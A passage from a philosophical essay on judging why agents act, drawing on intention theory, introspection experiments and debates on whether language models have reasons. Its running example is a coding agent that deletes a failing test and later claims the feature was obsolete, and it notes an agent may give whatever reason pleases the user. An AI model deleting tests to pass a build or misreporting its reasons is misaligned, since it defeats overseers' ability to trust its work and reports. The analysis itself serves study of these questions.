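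Guaranteeing an outcome may also leave an agent's action unchanged because the agent had several aims. Ward and colleagues describe a different Alice, who gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction, none of which would be enough on its own to make her give. If she were going to get the deduction anyway, she might still donate for the other two benefits, even though the deduction was one of her reasons. Their full definition therefore allows a set of outcomes to be guaranteed together, as long as no smaller set would change the action. Alice also receives a newsletter, but it never belongs to such a set.

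Ward and colleagues applied the behavioural version of their definition to existing systems, including a program trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to collect a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When researchers put it in front of the program, the program still ran to the end, so getting the coin had not been a sufficient reason for its route. Programs trained with the coin in varying places did change course.

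They also tested GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model. They told it to make a user say "banana", and it hinted at a long yellow fruit. GPT-4 stopped hinting when the user mentioned a banana first, but kept hinting when the user mentioned an apple.

In another test, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Taken at face value, this means GPT-4 intended the user to learn how to make explosives, since it stopped helping once that outcome was certain. Ward and colleagues suggest two other explanations: GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or the name may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm. In either case, the added sentence did more than guarantee the outcome. A judge who uses this test has to avoid giving the agent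 any other reason to behave differently.

### Intending something while doubting that it will work

An agent can intend to do something without expecting to succeed. Agents often prepare for failure, and people sometimes mistake this for a sign that they were never serious. In a well-known example of Davidson's, a man writes heavily on a page, trying to make ten legible carbon copies. He isn't confident that the pressure is reaching the bottom sheet, but if all ten copies come out legible, he has made them intentionally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Intention* discusses the case as a challenge to the view that people who do something intentionally believe that they are doing it.

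Defenders of that view can reply that the man intends only to make as many copies as he can. This is less convincing if he needs exactly ten and will throw the batch away if one is illegible. They can also reply that he may be confident of making ten copies eventually, if he can check the bottom sheet and start again. But if he has only one set of paper, his doubt remains, and he is still pressing hard in order to make ten.

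A third reply is to require only partial belief, which comes in degrees. According to a review of Richard Holton's *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Holton thinks an intention requires at most a partial belief that one will succeed.

Holton also thinks that intentions can be partial. Suppose someone plans to return their overdue library books today. They may not get to the library in time, so they also plan to renew the books online if necessary. Each plan is a partial intention because it accompanies another plan for the same end. They don't expect to carry out both, so the demand for consistency doesn't apply between the two plans in the usual way. The demand for means-end coherence still applies, so they have to pack both the books and their laptop or give up one of the plans.

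The laptop is consistent with this person sincerely wanting to return the books, and it helps to identify why they wanted to, because returning and renewing have little in common except that both stop the books from being overdue. If they had said they wanted to return the books so that another reader could borrow them, renewal would be an odd backup. In the census case, too, the officials' approaches to different agencies had the citizenship question in common.

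Not every plan for failure serves the original end, though. Someone who will go travelling if no medical school accepts them has planned what to do after giving up on becoming a doctor. Having such a plan is compatible with wanting to be a doctor.

The amount of preparation a judge should expect depends on the chance of failure and the penalty for preparing. In the build example, if the two methods fail independently, having a repair ready in case deletion fails raises the chance of a pass by only 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.03. That doesn't justify a penalty of 0.05, so a judge should infer nothing from the lack of a backup. Having a deletion ready in case repair fails raises the chance by 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.38.

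If an agent can make two attempts and cares only about a passing build, it should try to repair the code before deleting the test. Repairing first and deleting only if that fails is worth 0.55 + 0.40 × 0.85 = 0.89, while deleting first and repairing only if that fails is worth 0.85 + 0.05 × 0.55, or about 0.88. An honest attempt at repair before the deletion therefore doesn't show that the agent was reluctant to delete the test, though a programmer might read it that way. With these numbers, the agent could have tried repair first because that order is worth more.

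### When to reconsider

An agent that keeps trying a hopeless plan may have failed to reconsider it. Wooldridge's *An Introduction to Multiagent Systems* describes experiments by David Kinny and Michael Georgeff that compared "bold" agents, which never reconsidered a plan before finishing it, with "cautious" agents, which reconsidered after every action. Bold agents did better when the environment changed slowly, because cautious ones wasted time deliberating. When it changed quickly, cautious agents tended to do better, because they noticed when a plan could no longer work and when new opportunities came up.

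Reconsidering is worthwhile only if it changes the agent's mind, and the agent can't know in advance whether it will. It therefore needs a way to decide when to reconsider that takes much less effort than reconsidering. A simple trigger is a mismatch between what the plan led the agent to expect and what happened. The traveller, for example, should think again about his flight when he sees that the airport road is closed.

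Before drawing conclusions from an agent's persistence, a judge should check whether the agent knows the plan may fail. Suppose an investor says he bought shares for the profit, and he keeps them after the company collapses. If he saw the news and understood it, profit looks like a poor explanation of why he kept the shares, though it may still explain why he bought them.

Philosophers also disagree about whether it is irrational to drop an intention for no new reason. *In defense of a strong persistence requirement on intention* defends Bratman's view that rationality sets strict limits on this. Sergio Tenenbaum holds that it sets none, and others defend weaker limits. If Tenenbaum is right, even a perfectly rational agent may give up an end it could still achieve, so giving up is weaker evidence against a stated reason than Cohen and Levesque's definition suggests.

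### Where the check fails

A lack of persistence doesn't prove that the agent had a different motive, though treating it as proof would be the most common mistake. A man who takes up running to lose weight and quits after one wet morning still ran that morning to lose weight, but he wasn't very committed to it. Cohen and Levesque define commitment, and someone can act for a reason without being committed to it for long.

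This mistake is especially tempting in cases of weakness of will. Holton describes a resolution as an intention paired with a second intention not to abandon the first when tempted. Someone who resolves to stop smoking may throw away their cigarettes and ask their friends not to offer them any, then buy a packet two days later. The purchase shows that the resolution failed, but the earlier precautions are good evidence that it was sincere, because someone only pretending would have little reason to make smoking harder for themselves in private.

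People also stop when they run out of energy, time or attention. *Resisting, recognizing, and returning*, a review of research on persistence, points out that people pause and resume most everyday goals many times. They may fail to persist because they did not act, even though they never gave up. Someone who doesn't look for a broom after the hoover breaks may be exhausted or busy with a crying child. A judge can learn more from whether they go back to cleaning the floor when they next have a free half-hour.

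Habit can also mislead in the other direction, by keeping an agent going after its goal has been met. A person who has hoovered every Tuesday for years may do it on a Tuesday when the floor is already clean. They would fail the test of stopping once the goal is met, but that doesn't show they secretly had a different goal. They may have formed the habit to keep the floor clean, even if that goal played no part in what they did that morning.

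Some agents have no way to try again. A voter who marks the wrong candidate can't get the ballot back once it is in the box, so leaving the mistake uncorrected doesn't show that the voter didn't care who won. The language-model agent may also be unable to try again if the programmer lets it run the build only once, or lets it delete files but not edit the code. It would then stop after a failed attempt whatever its aim was. But the programmer can give it more attempts and the missing permission, and run it again from the same point.

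## Whether people know the reasons they act on

Nobody can rerun the events that led to a person's action, so a judge often has to ask the person why they did it. The answer helps only if the person was in a position to know. Most people assume they know their own reasons, but since the 1970s psychologists have found many cases where this assumption seems wrong.

### When people misreport what influenced them

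Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their choices and judgements. In their best-known experiment, they asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was of the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had an effect when the researchers asked whether it might have.

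In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words before a word-association task. Those who had learned "ocean-moon" were more likely to say "Tide" when the researchers asked for the name of a detergent. Across eight such hints, the share of students who gave the expected word rose from 10% to 20%. Nearly all could remember the pairs, but they explained their answers by saying that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

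People also report being influenced by things that had no effect on them. Students who watched a documentary while a power saw ran in the hall outside rated the film no lower than students who watched in quiet, but 55% of those who heard the saw said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings.

Nisbett and Wilson argue that when people are asked why they responded as they did, they answer by judging what would plausibly cause that kind of response. Someone who says they enjoyed a party because they liked the people may only have asked themselves why people enjoy parties, and then checked that nobody they strongly disliked was there, so an outsider could have given the same answer.

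Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this with a job application. They varied five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. Readers rated the applicant on four qualities and said how much each detail had influenced each rating. Outsiders who saw no application guessed how such details would influence them. For intelligence, the readers' reports correlated 0.94 with the actual effects (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation), but the outsiders' guesses correlated 0.98. For liking, sympathy and flexibility, the readers' correlations were −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, and the outsiders' were about as poor.

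Nisbett and Wilson concluded that the readers were right about intelligence only because everyone knows what is supposed to affect it. They proposed treating a report as evidence of self-awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess, and a judge can use the same standard.

### What those experiments leave open

Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had looked for situations in which people would be wrong, although they were bad at predicting which influences would work. They also acknowledged that some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. If a hint raises the share of people giving a response from 10% to 20%, about half of those who gave it would have done so anyway, so a student who explains the answer by saying "my mother uses Tide" may be naming the more important cause.

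Critics objected that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the "processes" they said people can't report, and that some of their statistical tests were unsuitable. In the job application experiment, each reader saw only one version, so nobody could work out how the spilled coffee had affected any one reader. The researchers compared group averages and calculated each correlation from only five pairs of averages. A reanalysis of the data found evidence that readers had some access to what had influenced them.

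The experiment also can't distinguish a shopper who correctly reports her reason from one who confabulates. A shopper might tire of comparing stockings by the time she reaches the last pair, and pick it because it strikes her as the softest. Position is then an explanatory reason for her choice, but her motivating reason is the softness, and she has reported it correctly. If she instead picked the last pair and only then found something to praise in it, she is confabulating. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes a related criticism, that researchers have confused the causes of a decision with the deciding itself, and that only the deciding is a proper target for introspection.

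This defence of the shopper doesn't help a judge who needs the explanatory reason. A manager may sincerely say that she rejected an applicant for seeming inexperienced, when the applicant's foreign name made the experience seem inadequate to her. She has reported a motivating reason but left out the influence of the name, which is what an employment tribunal most needs to know about.

### Patients whose brain hemispheres can't communicate

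Surgeons have treated some people with severe epilepsy by cutting the main bundle of nerve fibres between the brain's two hemispheres. In most of these "split-brain" patients, only the left hemisphere can speak. Each hemisphere sees the opposite side of the visual field, so a researcher can show something to the silent hemisphere without the speaking one seeing it.

In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a chicken claw to the left hemisphere of a patient known as P.S. and a snow scene to his right hemisphere. P.S. then pointed to related pictures. His right hand, which the left hemisphere controls, chose a chicken, and his left hand chose a shovel. When the researchers asked why, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. In a similar test, researchers showed the word "walk" to a patient's silent hemisphere. The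 patient stood up and, when asked why, said he was going to get a Coke.

Split-brain patients provide the clearest cases of confabulation, because the researchers know what prompted the action and know that the speaking hemisphere never saw it. The patients explained their actions fluently and didn't seem to notice that they lacked this information. But surgery had cut the connection that would normally have carried it to the speaking hemisphere, so these cases show that people can confabulate, but not how often people with intact brains do.

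### Explaining a choice one did not make

*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) reports an experiment that asked ordinary people to explain choices they had not made. The 120 participants each saw 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and chose the more attractive face in each pair. After some choices, the experimenter handed the participant the chosen photograph and asked for an explanation of the choice. In three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

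Participants noticed the switch immediately in only 46 of 354 switched trials, or 13%. Including switches they noticed later or reported in the interview afterwards, they detected at most 26%. Whether the two faces looked alike made no difference, but having unlimited time to choose helped a little. The researchers called the effect "choice blindness".

Some participants gave reasons that can't have been true of their original choice. They might say they had picked a woman for her dark hair when the woman they had picked was blonde. Others gave reasons that fitted only the original face, such as a smile when the photograph they were holding showed someone solemn, so they still had some memory of their real choice. Most comments were too general to assign to either face.

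Independent raters found no difference in certainty, detail or emotion between these explanations and the ones participants gave when there had been no switch. For a judge, a confident and specific account is therefore poor evidence that the speaker is remembering their actual reasons.

Johansson told the BPS Research Digest that interviews afterwards ruled out the possibility that participants had noticed the switch and were too polite to mention it. In a thesis at Lund University, Vogel found that people still miss false feedback when the experimenter has told them to look for it.

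A better objection is that the participants may have changed their minds. Someone holding the switched photograph and admiring the woman's earrings may by then prefer her. They would be right about what they now like in her, and wrong only in thinking that this was why they pointed a moment earlier. The experiment also does not show that people misreport their reasons when nobody has tricked them. Johansson and colleagues mention the "radical" reading that confabulation is the norm, but they draw no conclusion about the mechanism.

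Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, repeated the experiment with one change. In one of each participant's three switched trials, the experimenter handed the photograph back face down and held an "elicitation interview" before the participant could look at it. The experimenter asked what the participant had been seeing, hearing and feeling as the choice began, and steered them back to that moment whenever they started to justify the choice or generalise. After the interview, participants detected 80% of the switches. Without it, they did about as badly as Johansson's participants.

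The interview took longer, kept the wrong face out of sight and made people go back over their choice, so it is hard to say which of these helped. Detecting the switch shows only that people remembered which face they had chosen. Nobody could check whether the reasons they gave in the interview were the ones they had acted on. Still, the result suggests that a sensible rule for judges is to have interviewees describe how they made a decision before showing them its outcome or asking them to defend it.

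### Comparing what people say with what they choose

Testing whether people report their reasons accurately requires an independent measure of what moved them. To get one, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had each participant make 100 choices between homes to rent or films to watch. A table listed nine attributes of each option, such as a home's size and the quality of its kitchen. The five studies had 1,144 participants in total.

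The method works because different priorities lead to different choices. Suppose someone gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen a weight of 0.20. Home A scores 0.9 for size and 0.1 for its kitchen, so its value is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.20 × 0.1 = 0.695. Home B scores 0.4 for size and 1.0 for its kitchen, so its value is 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.20 × 1.0 = 0.50. This person takes Home A, while someone with the two weights reversed would take Home B. After a person makes 100 such choices, a statistical model can estimate the weights they have been using.

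Many people don't weigh every attribute by its importance when they choose between options. They may go by one attribute, treat several as equally important, or just count how many attributes favour each option. Morris and colleagues fitted a model to each participant and found that the full calculation best described only 40% of them, although earlier research had assumed that everyone did it. They also compared each person's results with what that person said afterwards.

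| | Homes, same set of choices for everyone | Homes, different choices for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between reported and estimated weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, leaving out people who used one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Share who correctly identified their method (17% by chance) | 35% | 36% | 47% |

These results surprised specialists. Morris and colleagues described the study of homes to 147 decision scientists, who on average predicted a correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and none predicted a higher figure. But the scientists were almost exactly right about the share of people who would identify their own method.

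To test whether participants might have worked out their weights by looking back over their choices, as an outsider could, Morris and colleagues showed other people all of a participant's choices and paid them according to how well they identified the weights. The participants still did better, with an average correlation 0.17 higher for homes and 0.25 higher for films. By Nisbett and Wilson's own standard, the participants had some awareness of how they chose. They could have been relying on private beliefs about their tastes instead of introspection, but people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, which counts against this.

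Both bodies of research can be right. Morris and colleagues told participants to pay attention to how they chose, then asked about considerations the participants had in front of them. Nisbett and Wilson mostly asked about influences that nobody would treat as a consideration, such as an item's position on a table. People seem fairly good at saying how much the points they weighed counted, and bad at detecting influences they never thought about. Researchers have since used the same comparison of weights to test language models.

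A judge should be careful about applying the favourable result to a particular person. Accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and people who considered themselves insightful did no better than others. The choices were also repeated, low-stakes and unembarrassing. Morris and colleagues expect less accuracy in social choices, where people may prefer not to know what is influencing them. The person who hoovers early is making such a choice, because wanting to annoy a neighbour is an unattractive motive.

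### Knowing a reason without observing oneself

The experiments treat people as observers of their own minds, which several philosophers think is a mistake. Anscombe holds that agents know their own actions "without observation". On her view, someone sawing a plank doesn't have to watch their arm to know that they are sawing, or that they are doing it to make a shelf.

She illustrated the difference with a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man buys margarine and the detective writes "butter", the detective's record is wrong. If the man's own list has "butter" on it, he has bought the wrong thing. An intention is like the man's list. When it doesn't match what happens, the mistake is in what the agent did.

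Singh explains that Anscombe treats a motive as an interpretation of an action, not as its cause. Someone who says they acted out of gratitude is asking us to see the action as returning a good deed. They can know this without knowing what prompted them to act.

Richard Moran argues in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001) that people have authority about their own minds because they can make up their minds. If a friend asks whether you intend to come to dinner, you think about the dinner and decide, rather than searching your memory for signs of an intention. Moran contrasts this with a gambler who has resolved to quit and studies his record to predict whether he will. The gambler may predict accurately, but he is treating himself as he would treat somebody else, and his resolution depends on his deciding whether to quit.

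Kieran Setiya argues in *Reasons without Rationalism* (2007) that knowing one's reason is part of acting for it. On his account, someone who acts for a reason has a belief about what they are doing and why, and this belief helps to guide and motivate the action. One objection is that the agent seems to form the belief before there is evidence for it. Paul Grice compared forming a belief this way to "licensed wishful thinking". Setiya replies that people are entitled to such beliefs about things they know how to do.

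### Whether these accounts survive the experiments

Most of the experiments tested memory and knowledge of causes, so they do little to undermine Anscombe's or Moran's views. The shopper knew she was looking for the best stockings, and participants in the face experiment presumably knew which face they were choosing as they pointed. Even Nisbett and Wilson grant that a person may know better than an observer whether he or she was pursuing a particular intention.

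Moran's account may also explain why people give wrong answers about their past choices. A person who is still choosing can answer "Why her?" by looking at the face and considering what there is to like. If they use the same method after the choice, they find a reason for liking whichever face they are holding. The method feels the same in both cases, which may be why the false explanations were as confident as the true ones. So Moran's kind of authority covers only what a person is deciding now, not why they acted last week.

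The patient who stood up to get a Coke is a harder case, because he gave his reason while he was still walking. Anscombe's defenders could say that he formed the intention as he answered, and that from then on he really was going to get a Coke. This is plausible, but the reason would then explain the rest of his walk and not his standing up. An observer who heard only his answer could not tell that he had formed the intention after he stood up.

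Setiya's account has more trouble with self-deception. Suppose the person with the hoover sincerely believes they are hoovering early because there will be no time later, but the prospect of annoying the neighbour is really what gets them out of bed. If acting for a reason requires believing that it is one's reason, they are not acting in order to annoy the neighbour, and the prospect of annoyance is only a cause. That seems too generous to them, particularly if they also leave the quiet setting off and start with the shared wall. Someone who accepts Setiya's account could reply that the person does believe annoying the neighbour is their reason but hasn't admitted it to themselves, since the belief need not be conscious. But then we can no longer learn what they believe from their sincere answer, and the judge must again rely on the evidence of their conduct.

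### How a stated reason can become true

The philosopher Victoria McGeer argues that describing our own minds is partly a way of regulating ourselves. When people tell others what they want or intend, the others can hold them to it, and the speakers then adjust their conduct to fit what they said. On this view, people have authority about their own minds largely because they can make what they say come true.

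Suppose the person tells the neighbour, "I only hoover early when I have no time later." The neighbour can now complain if the person hoovers at seven on a free day. The person knows this, so they wait until ten on their next free day. Their stated reason now correctly describes when they hoover, even if they had a different reason the first time.

One possible mechanism, proposed by David Velleman, is that people want to understand what they are doing and therefore tend to do what they expect of themselves. Bratman objects that, on this view, someone who expects to trip over a step should feel an urge to trip, but they don't. McGeer's account avoids the problem by relying on commitments that other people can enforce, though it works less well for reasons that nobody else hears.

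Some experiments suggest that explanations affect later choices. In follow-up studies of choice blindness, participants who had accepted a switched face as their own choice tended to favour it when they saw the same pair again. A false account of a past choice helped to shape a later one, though this is not quite the regulation McGeer describes, because the participants were not keeping a promise.

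This makes behaviour after someone states a reason weaker evidence that it was their reason all along. If the person was quiet on several free mornings after the conversation with the neighbour, they may have been living up to what they said. Their behaviour on free mornings before anyone asked is better evidence of whether lack of time was the reason.

In "Rationalization Is Rational" (2020), the psychologist Fiery Cushman goes further and defends rationalization in the everyday sense of justifying an action after the fact. Cushman accepts that the reasons people construct afterwards often played no part in what they did. But many actions come from instinct, habit or social custom, which can contain useful information that the person has never put into words. By working out what beliefs and desires would have made the action sensible, people can extract some of this information and use it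 in later reasoning. For example, a cook who has always rested meat before carving may decide that resting keeps the juices in, and then apply the idea to a dish no one taught them to make.

The process can just as easily go wrong. A manager who has avoided hiring older applicants out of habitual prejudice may conclude that they learn slowly, and then reject them as a matter of policy. Cushman's argument requires only that habits and customs be sensible often enough for constructing such explanations to be useful. It gives no reason to think the constructed explanation is true of the original action, since one of its premises is that the explanation may be false.

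### What the timing of a reason tells a judge

A reason stated before someone settles on an action can guide that action. Stating it may even strengthen its influence, because other people can object if the action doesn't fit. A reason stated afterwards may be an accurate memory, as the reports in Morris and colleagues' study often were, but stating it can influence only what the person does next.

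A stated reason can explain an action only if the agent had it when deciding to act, which may be long before the action. The officials in the census case announced their reason long before the census, but too late for it to explain why they began trying to add the question. A judge should first establish when the agent made the decision, then look for the earliest record of the reason.

Nisbett and Wilson expected explanations to become more stereotyped over time, because people forget what was actually present and fall back on what usually causes such behaviour. So when the only statement available was made late, it helps to compare it with what an outsider would have guessed. If someone says they hoovered at seven because there was no time later, anyone who knew their schedule could have guessed the same, so the answer is little evidence that they know their own motives. If they add that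 they nearly left it until the next day but changed their mind when they found crumbs under the table, they have given details that an outsider would not guess and that someone else in the house may be able to confirm.

The same reasoning applies to the agent that deleted a failing test. Its statement that the feature was obsolete could have influenced that deletion only if the agent wrote it before choosing to delete the test. If the statement first appears in the final report, it may still lead the agent to delete the two passing tests that also cover the feature. A programmer who finds all three tests gone should check whether the agent wrote the statement before the first deletion before concluding that the agent was clearing out obsolete tests from the start.

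## Whether an artificial agent can act for reasons

When the programmer asks why a test is gone, the agent's answer can be true only if something in the agent functioned as a reason. This is easy to establish for one older kind of program, because its designers wrote the goals into it.

### Agents built from explicit goals

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a program that stores goals, ready-made plans for reaching them, and beliefs about its surroundings. The design draws on Bratman's planning theory. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) shows how such an agent can explain what it did.

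In the main example, an agent wants coffee and has three ways to get it. The kitchen has free but poor coffee, which the agent can get only with a staff card, either its own or a colleague's. Ann's office has decent free coffee, but only when Ann is there. The shop sells good coffee at a high price. The program stores this as a tree, with the goal (getting coffee) at the top, the three options below it, and the steps of each option below them.

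Suppose the agent fetches its own card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee. It also had money and could have borrowed a colleague's card, but Ann was out. If someone asks why it fetched its own card, the program works upwards from that action and collects the goals, conditions and preferences it finds on the way. The answer has six parts:

- it wanted kitchen coffee;
- it had its own card;
- a staff card was available;
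- Ann was not in her office;
- it preferred its own card to a colleague's;
- it preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

When asked why it fetched its own card instead of a colleague's, the program leaves out whatever the two options have in common. The remaining explanation is that it had its own card and preferred to use it.

The agent's answer comes from the same tree that produced its action, so it cannot cite a goal it was not pursuing. Other parts of the answer are less reliable. The program infers the agent's preferences from its choice rather than looking them up, so an agent that picked at random between the kitchen and the shop would still report that it preferred the kitchen. The program also mentions Ann's absence simply because it ruled out an option, but her absence made no difference if the agent would have gone to the kitchen even with Ann at her desk.

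One can also question whether a goal in a tree is a desire. A programmer could rename "get coffee" as "G17" and the agent would behave exactly as before, so the label is not evidence of a desire. Ward (2026) proposes that a state which directs behaviour represents something only if it can be separated from particular behaviours. The coffee goal meets this standard fairly well, since the agent can pursue it by three routes. Even if someone denies that the program wants coffee, its answer still accurately describes how it came to fetch the card.

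Accurate explanations do not always help people. Winikoff tested the explanations on people and found some evidence that they preferred the contrastive kind. But giving an explanation had no clear benefit over giving none, and in some situations the full explanation was worse than none.

### What language models represent

Nobody writes a goal tree for a language model. The model turns text into long lists of numbers, passes them through many layers of calculation, and gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of one. Training sets the model's weights, which normally stay fixed while people use it. Its activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular text. When an agent writes that it deleted a test because a feature was obsolete, it produces that sentence in the same way as any other, so the design doesn't guarantee that it is true.

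Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace the disputes about language models to deeper disagreements about language and cognition. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, split the problem into two more manageable questions: whether models have internal states that represent the world, and whether they have stable dispositions to act. They think the evidence for representation is strong and the question about action is open.

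Some of the evidence comes from the board game Othello. Researchers trained a model on lists of moves without describing the board or the rules. They trained a second, simpler program, called a probe, to read the state of all 64 squares from the model's activations, and the probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time. The model did equally well in games that began with an opening move the researchers had left out of its training. Other experiments show that changing a model's internal states changes what it writes, so the model uses at least some of the information that probes find there.

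An agent can represent something without believing it. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, point out that current probes can't distinguish belief from what Bratman calls acceptance, which is treating something as true for present purposes. A lawyer can accept that a client is innocent while preparing the defence, yet believe otherwise. The language-model agent might likewise treat fax export as obsolete while trying to finish the build, yet list it as a current feature when someone asks for a user manual. A programmer has to watch what the agent does in both settings to find this out.

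Goldstein and Levinstein's example of action is coding agents, which break a large task into smaller ones, run tests and change course when a plan fails. It is natural to say that such an agent has beliefs about the code and wants to satisfy the user. Goldstein and Levinstein also give reasons for caution: the agent's goals come from the user's prompt, each session starts with no memory of the last, and training may have produced competing tendencies instead of an ordered set of goals.

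The first two worries are not very serious when applied to stated reasons. A taxi driver gets the destination from a passenger but still turns left in order to reach it. A reason for deleting a test has to last only as long as it takes to decide to delete it, and some agents now keep notes between sessions anyway.

Instability is more troubling, because if a small change in the wording of a request leads to very different behaviour, it is hard to say that the model is pursuing anything. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies. Each session may produce a separate agent with its own goals, so that an agent playing chess has no interest in a poem another agent wrote. Or the model may have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, that explains all the variation, and it may not always say what it believes. The second reply would support the claim that the model has goals but make its explanations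 less trustworthy, because an agent that aims to please may also give whatever reason it expects the user to like.

### Arguing from what models can do

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) begin with the simpler claim that ChatGPT understands questions and answers them. They argue that anything that answers questions performs actions, anything that acts has intentions, and anything with intentions has goals. They also argue that anything that reliably gives correct answers knows things, and so believes them. They conclude that ChatGPT is a full cognitive agent.

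They offer each step as evidence, not as a definition of a mind. If we see Jones standing over a corpse with a knife, we conclude that he is the murderer, although he could be innocent. They say that imagining machines that behave like us but lack minds likewise shows only that our evidence could mislead us, which we already knew. They also reject the complaint that a model is just autocomplete, since a van Gogh is pigment suspended in oil but is not only that.

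The comparison with Jones has a weakness. Standing over a corpse with a knife is good evidence of guilt because innocent people rarely do it, but a system trained on an enormous amount of human writing would probably sound like someone with beliefs and goals whether or not it had any. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) also accepts that people's judgements about chatbots reflect anthropomorphizing assumptions, which is some reason to distrust first impressions. Cappelen and Dever reply that sceptics must name the feature a model lacks and show that minds require it. That is a fair demand on someone who says that models have no minds, but not on someone who only finds the evidence weaker than it looks.

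Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue in the opposite direction. They claim that a model's words could have literal meaning only if the model had certain kinds of intentions, which it cannot plausibly have. If they are right, the agent that wrote "the test covered an obsolete feature" has not stated a reason. The programmer could still use the sentence as evidence, just as a driver can use an oil warning light, which has no intentions but can still be accurate or inaccurate.

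Even if Cappelen and Dever are entirely right, the agent's explanation could still be false. The shoppers who chose between identical stockings certainly had minds, but they were wrong about what had influenced them.

### Looking for intentions inside the model

The philosopher Iwan Williams compares what researchers have found inside models with five properties that philosophers associate with intentions. As Friedman and Duede set them out, an intention:

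- has the function of making the world match its content;
- can concern something in the more distant future;
- can be abstract, so that different outcomes would satisfy it;
- involves commitment, which means that it fits with other intentions and resists reconsideration;
- is a core part of a system of plans.

Williams considers two candidates. One is a "function vector", a pattern that researchers extract after showing a model a few examples of a task, such as pairs of opposites. When researchers put this pattern into the model, the model performs that task. The other is an "output feature", a piece of internal activity that directly affects which token comes next. In one experiment, such features represented the rhyming word at the end of a line of verse before the model had written the rest of the line.

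Both candidates do reasonably well on the first three properties, though the evidence of looking ahead extends only about ten tokens. They do less well on commitment and planning. A model that has selected "hat" as its rhyme may still be influenced by "cat" as it writes the line, which looks unlike commitment. In a summary on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, Williams calls the overall result mixed because models have states that resemble human intentions in many respects but differ from them in important ways.

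Friedman and Duede answer that people also let a fallback influence how they carry out their first choice. Someone who packs a laptop along with their overdue library books is still committed to returning the books. This is a good reply to the claim that "cat" rules out commitment to "hat", but it doesn't show that the model is committed. To show that, we would need to know what the model does when its first choice becomes unavailable, or when someone offers it a slightly better option.

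*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) concluded that models probably lack sustained intentions arranged in a hierarchy. Since then, coding agents have become able to write out a plan and follow it over many steps. Such a plan is partly in the text the agent has written, so looking only at the model's activations could miss it.

### Whether models think or only associate

Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn't think*, argue that ChatGPT does not think because thinkers are by nature rational, in the sense that they mostly respond correctly to their evidence. If ChatGPT thought, they say, it would not be rational, because its evidence would consist of statistical patterns among words, and these do not support conclusions about the world.

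One reply is that patterns among words can be good evidence about the world. Someone who has never left their village can learn that Paris is the capital of France from how often people write that it is. Goldstein and Levinstein add that a capable enough system could form hypotheses about what produced the text it reads. The Othello model's internal representation of the board looks like a modest example.

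In *How LLMs Might Think*, Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) dispute the other premise. They argue that a system that is irrational in this sense still makes inferences, though incorrect ones, and that inferring is a kind of thinking, so the system would think. This argument is less decisive than it sounds, because Stoljar and Zhang could reply that a system that never responds correctly to its evidence isn't making inferences at all. Similarly, someone who makes one illegal move in chess is still playing chess, but someone whose every move is illegal is not.

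Gottlieb and colleagues think that if models have minds at all, those minds probably only associate one thing with another rather than reason. They tell association from reasoning by what can change a mental habit. Someone who was sick after eating a fish dish may feel ill at the smell of it for years, even after learning that the cause was poison somebody had added, not the fish. An argument won't break the association, but experience can, either through repeated exposure to one thing without the other or through a reward or punishment.

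They then examine the ways of changing a model. Suppose a model has seen only the sentence "colorless green ideas sleep furiously". More training on ordinary text will gradually weaken the link between "sleep" and "furiously". Low ratings from people will stop a model from calling questions stupid, much as punishment would. Adjusting how randomly the model picks its words is more like putting an electrode in someone's brain, since it addresses no particular association. That leaves conversation, where people do seem to give models reasons. The argument against counting this runs as follows:

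1. To act for a reason, an agent must believe the consideration in question.
2. A model's beliefs, if it has any, are stored in its weights.
3. Conversation does not change the weights.
4. So nothing a model learns in conversation can be its motivating reason.

If this is right, a note in the project files could never be the agent's reason for deleting the fax test, however closely its deletions followed the note's contents.

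The second step is the weak one. Goldstein and Levinstein distinguish lasting beliefs, which would be in a model's weights, from beliefs it holds while processing a text, which would be in its activations. A person with severe amnesia can read a "wet paint" sign and walk round the bench because the paint is wet, even if they will forget the sign within ten minutes. Gottlieb and colleagues concede that models can pick up a new rule from examples in a prompt, and that this does not look much like learning by association. For example, given that 1 goes with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7, a model can work out that 4 goes with 9.

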